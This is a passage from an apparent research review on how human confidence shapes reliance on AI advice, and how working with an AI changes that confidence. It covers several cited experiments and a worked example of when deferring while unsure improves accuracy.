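Confidence can affect deference even when the switch rate stays the same, because calibration can raise confidence in some answers and lower it in others. For example, someone might keep two answers they would have given up and give up two they would have kept. Trained people more often went with whichever side was more confident, themselves or the AI, which suggests that training changed which answers they gave up.

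Trained people ended up wrong less often than the others when the AI was right, but about as often when the AI was wrong. Their final accuracy was higher, but they were also more accurate before they saw the AI's answer, averaging 78%. The training had shown them the right answers to 20 questions, so it may have taught them about incomes as well as their own confidence. When people's first answers differed from the AI's, training did not significantly affect final accuracy. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that calibration helped people choose better between their own answer and the AI's.

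Because trained people went with the more confident side, they made more errors than untrained people when the AI was confident and wrong, or unsure and right. They made fewer errors when the AI's confidence matched whether it was right.

Two other attempts to correct how people judge their own abilities had little effect on reliance. In *Knowing About Knowing*, a tutorial made people's assessments of their own performance more accurate, but the improvement in reliance was not statistically significant. The tutorial addressed general self-confidence, which may matter less than confidence in a particular answer. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), prompting people to reflect on their own confidence did not substantially improve their reliance.

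### Changing confidence without changing accuracy

Experiments on perception can separate confidence from accuracy more cleanly. Desender, Boldt and Yeung (2018) did this in *Subjective Confidence Predicts Information Seeking in Decision Making* by varying both the strength of the evidence and how mixed it was. For example, when people judge whether a group of patches is mostly red or blue, the task can be hard because every patch is only faintly red, or because the patches are strongly red on average but vary a lot. Desender and colleagues matched the conditions for accuracy, but people felt less confident when the evidence was mixed.

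The 20 participants could get more information before answering, and they did so more often in the low-confidence condition. A second experiment with 50 people had the same result. In *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making*, lower confidence was associated with choosing to see the display again more often, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy and response time. These results suggest that doubt itself makes people look for more evidence. But none of these experiments involved advice from a machine, and looking for more evidence is more like asking for advice than accepting it.

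*Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* (Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues, 2020) came closer to testing switching. In the first of three experiments, 28 people judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right, rated their confidence, then saw more dots and answered again. To raise confidence without raising accuracy, the researchers used people's tendency to base their confidence mainly on evidence for their choice rather than evidence against it. The second set of dots always moved in the correct direction, so people who had made a mistake had good reason to change their minds.

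The more people's confidence rose, the larger the drop in how often they changed their minds, with a correlation of −0.69. The same pattern appeared in the other two experiments. Brain recordings in one of them suggested that after a confident choice, people kept processing evidence for it but largely stopped processing evidence against it.

This is good but not conclusive evidence that confidence affects switching. The average rise in confidence was small, and the correlation compares people whose confidence responded differently to the same displays. Rollwage and colleagues randomised the displays but could not randomise how strongly each person's confidence responded, so people who responded more may have differed in other ways that made them stick to their choices.

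The new evidence was also more dots, with no advice from a person or machine. People might ignore contrary dots when they feel sure but still take notice when a machine contradicts them. Researchers could test this by replacing the second set of dots with an AI's answer. They could alter confidence using existing methods. *A robust confidence–accuracy dissociation via criterion attraction* cites experiments that did this by changing attention or arousal, or by stimulating the brain with magnetic pulses.

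### How AI changes people's confidence

People's confidence may affect whether they follow an AI, and working with the AI can also change that confidence. In *As Confidence Aligns*, 270 people each made 40 income predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 more alone. The AI was right 80% of the time and displayed an average confidence of 80.4%. People working alone were right about 64% of the time.

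The researchers measured the gap between each person's average confidence and the AI's. Someone who averaged 70%, for example, had a gap of 10.4 points. The gap shrank when people worked with the AI, and when they worked alone again, it was still smaller than at the start. With the AI, people rated their confidence in their first answer to each question before they saw the AI's answer, so the change must have carried over from earlier questions. It made no detectable difference whether the AI advised them, worked with them as an equal or made the final decision itself. Telling people after each question whether they had been right weakened the effect.

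Some people who had been surer than the AI became less sure, and some who had been less sure became surer. The researchers took this as evidence that the AI had not simply boosted everyone's confidence. But people whose first ratings are unusually high or low often give more ordinary ones later, which could explain some of the movement in both directions. Every participant also saw an AI with about the same average confidence. The evidence would be much stronger if another group had worked with an AI that averaged 60% and had moved towards that figure instead.

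Copying an AI's confidence is risky for people who are less accurate than the AI. Most participants (201 of 270) were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its confidence made their calibration worse. Among people who received AI advice, those with poorer calibration more often failed to correct a mistake when the AI was right. A confident AI could therefore make people less willing to follow it. For example, someone who is 72% sure and believes an AI is 75% accurate should switch when it disagrees, but if working with the AI raises their confidence to 78%, they should keep their answer.

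The AI affected people's confidence in their final answers even more. When the AI acted as an adviser, the average gap fell from 7.9 points for first answers to 3.0 points for final ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also found that people were about a quarter of a point more confident in their decisions, on a 7-point scale, when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low.

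Advice can also raise people's confidence when the adviser doesn't express confidence. In the second event-planning experiment in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, people randomly assigned to receive an AI's plan were more confident in both themselves and the AI afterward than people who received none, so the advice must have caused the difference. As in the drone experiments, the effect depends on whether the advice supports what people already think. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), people's confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points when the AI agreed with their first answers and fell by 0.42 when it disagreed.

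### Confidence after human and AI advice

People may become more confident when they believe that advice comes from an algorithm. In *Human preferences toward algorithmic advice in a word association task*, Bogert, Lauharatanahirun and Schecter (2022) gave 154 people 18 puzzles in which they had to find a word linking three others, such as "cheese" for "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". After answering, participants received advice that supposedly came from an algorithm or a crowd of people. They changed 31% of their answers after algorithmic advice and 18% after advice from the crowd. The algorithm group also reported more confidence in their final answers, after the researchers accounted for initial confidence.

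The algorithm group nevertheless got fewer final answers right (66.5%, compared with 79.7% in the crowd group). The researchers took this as a sign that people made worse use of algorithmic advice, but most of the gap existed before anyone saw advice, so it greatly exaggerates the effect of the label. The published counts imply that the algorithm group got about 59% of their first answers right and the crowd group about 73%. Accuracy then rose by about 8 points in the algorithm group and 7 in the crowd group. The algorithm group did correct fewer of their wrong first answers (about 27%, compared with 33%), which is some evidence that people used the algorithmic advice less well.

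The Olympic study, *Trusting the AI rather than the expert*, found a much smaller difference in confidence. Its 273 participants estimated teams' chances of winning matches at the 2024 Games and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. Some matches came with an estimate labelled as an AI's, some with one labelled as an expert's and some with none. The researchers produced all the estimates themselves. Participants' confidence was about 0.1 points higher with the AI label than with the expert label, and lowest when they saw no estimate.

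The difference came almost entirely from field hockey, where it was 0.29 points. Football and handball showed no significant difference. The AI's estimates also did not influence people's answers significantly more than the expert's did. Participants rated their confidence only once for each match, after seeing any estimate, so the study cannot show whether they relied more on estimates when they were unsure beforehand.

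Following good advice does not always make people feel sure. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same man. For some of the pairs in one experiment, the 86 participants saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted their first answer. They switched answers in 43.6% of these cases and then rated their confidence in their final answer.

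People felt surer after correctly rejecting wrong advice than after giving a wrong final answer. But after accepting right advice, they felt no surer than after giving a wrong final answer. A low final confidence rating can therefore follow a good decision to switch. Kokje and colleagues did not ask how sure people were of their first answers, so the experiment does not show whether initial doubt made them switch.

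### Does deferring when unsure improve decisions?

Suppose a person takes the machine's answer whenever they feel unsure and otherwise keeps their own. The effect on accuracy is then

change in accuracy = share of answers that are unsure × (machine's accuracy on them − person's accuracy on them)

For example, someone makes 200 decisions and feels sure of 100 and unsure of the other 100. They get 150 right alone, and the machine gets 140 right. The table shows three possibilities.

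| | Person right on sure answers | Person right on unsure answers | Machine right on unsure answers | Total right when deferring if unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt marks likely errors, and the machine is equally good on all questions | 90 | 60 | 70 | 160 |
| Doubt is unrelated to errors | 75 | 75 | 70 | 145 |
| Doubt marks likely errors, but the machine struggles with the same questions | 90 | 60 | 50 | 140 |

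Deferring when unsure helps only in the first case, where the person is more likely to be wrong on the questions they doubt and the machine is more accurate than they are on those questions. If the machine were right 80% of the time on every question, deferring when unsure would also help in the second case, raising the number of correct answers from 150 to 155. But deferring on 100 random questions would work just as well, and deferring on every question would raise the number to 160.

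The tendency to defer can therefore help or harm. It lowered accuracy in Holbrook's drone experiments, where the robot's verdicts were random, and raised it in the experiment by Sanchez and colleagues, where the partners were much more accurate than the participants. In the share-price experiment, doubt made people more willing to follow the AI but did not help them tell when it was right. Unsure people accepted wrong advice about as often as right advice (43% and 41%).

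People can do better when they have other information. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes experiments in which people's reliance depended on their own confidence, the AI's displayed confidence and the AI's overall performance. Their strategy was close to optimal.

People miss some of the benefit of even a very accurate machine if they consult it only when they choose to. In another of Kokje's experiments, 80 people could ask for the verdict of an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. They asked on only 26.5% of the pairs where they had the choice, and were no more accurate overall than when they always saw the verdict. When the AI was right, they made more mistakes on pairs where they had not asked than on pairs where they saw its verdict. They probably felt sure of many of those wrong answers, and people who defer only when unsure cannot correct such mistakes by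 deferring.
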